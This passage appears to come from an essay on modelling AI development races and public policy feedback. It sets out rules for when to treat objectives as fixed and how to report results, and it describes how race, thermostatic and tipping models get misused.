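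Elections are the slowest route for a political response. In 2026, developers changed their plans within weeks of the break-ins, and the White House produced a voluntary agreement within about three months. Developers may also react to a law they expect before it passes. Public opinion starts to shift when people begin to worry, which may be years before a takeoff. So even a very fast takeoff doesn't justify treating objectives as fixed if it is still ten years away.

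### How to choose a model and report the result

Four rules follow from these comparisons.

1. Fix objectives when the forecast ends before the feedback could act. Beliefs about the risk may still have to change within the model.
2. Let objectives move when the forecast covers several elections, a change in who controls a company, or the repeal of a policy that people have had time to get used to.
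3. Run both versions and report both when they give different answers. It helps to say whether they disagree about direction or only about size, and whether they disagree during the policy or after it.
4. Never add a feedback loop if no data can limit its strength.

The last rule is the strictest, and the thermostatic model shows why it is needed. Its settled level of D can be written as

D = 1 + k(x − 0.2)

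where k is how strongly the public reacts. The table used k = 5. If k is 0, halving enmity cuts the risk from 20% to 11%. If k is 5 the risk is 13%, if k is 20 it is 16%, and with a strong enough reaction it stays very close to 20%. If the public reacts in the opposite direction, with k at −5, the risk falls to 9%. A modeller who can choose k freely can therefore get almost any answer in that range. This is the "endless degrees of freedom" that Stigler and Becker objected to.

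Data from other fields can sometimes limit how strong a feedback a model should assume. The climate model in *Determinants of emissions pathways in the coupled climate–social system*, for example, combines feedbacks already documented in several disciplines. An AI modeller could do the same with Wlezien's results, taking the strong response he found for defence and the weak or absent one for space as the ends of a range. A policy that does well across that range is a safe recommendation even if nobody knows the true strength. No data support the threshold of 0.85 or the jump to D = 4 in this comparison's tipping rule, so the rule can show what to look for but should not be used to supply a number for a forecast.

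A useful report also gives the starting values of e and D, the length of a period and the reason for choosing that length. For a tipping model, it should also give the results with the threshold set slightly higher and slightly lower, so readers can see whether the conclusion comes from the policy or from the threshold.

### How each kind of model is misused

The most common misuse of fixed models is to treat rivalry as unchangeable. Rendall and colleagues accept that regulation across borders is hard, and they note that critics of AI regulation, including the Trump administration, already cite the risk of losing ground to competitors. But a fixed race model doesn't imply that restraint is useless. In the running example, equal limits leave each state's chance of winning unchanged, and if only one state starts to count more harm, it is still about as likely to win safely. Armstrong and colleagues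 built their model partly to show that lower enmity makes a race safer, so it is odd to use such a model as proof that enmity can't change.

This misuse is fairly easy to spot. The analyst may not state D, may use the same enmity, e, for next year and for 2050, or may conclude that a race is unavoidable without testing how low e would have to be for that conclusion to fail. Most of these models can be rerun in a few minutes with e halved or D doubled, and an argument that fails under either change was really about values.

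A thermostatic model can encourage complacency because, if the public always demands more safety when danger rises, governments may seem able to wait for that demand. Waiting works only if people see the danger, governments respond in time, and everyone survives the accident from which they learn. An analyst who reports only the level at which safety settles has probably skipped these conditions. Opponents of regulation can also misuse the model by citing the rebound after a repeal and omitting the larger gain while the rule was in force.

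Analysts who use tipping models may be tempted to promise permanent change from a modest, temporary policy. Their conclusions are suspect if the threshold lies just below the level the proposed policy would reach, if they discuss only pushes that worked, or if they change the direction of the feedback to fit events. For example, an analyst could explain Anthropic's dropped pledge by saying that competition weakens a company's values, and its later delay by saying that competition makes a company value caution more. Unless the analyst said beforehand when each effect would dominate, the two explanations together would fit anything the company did.
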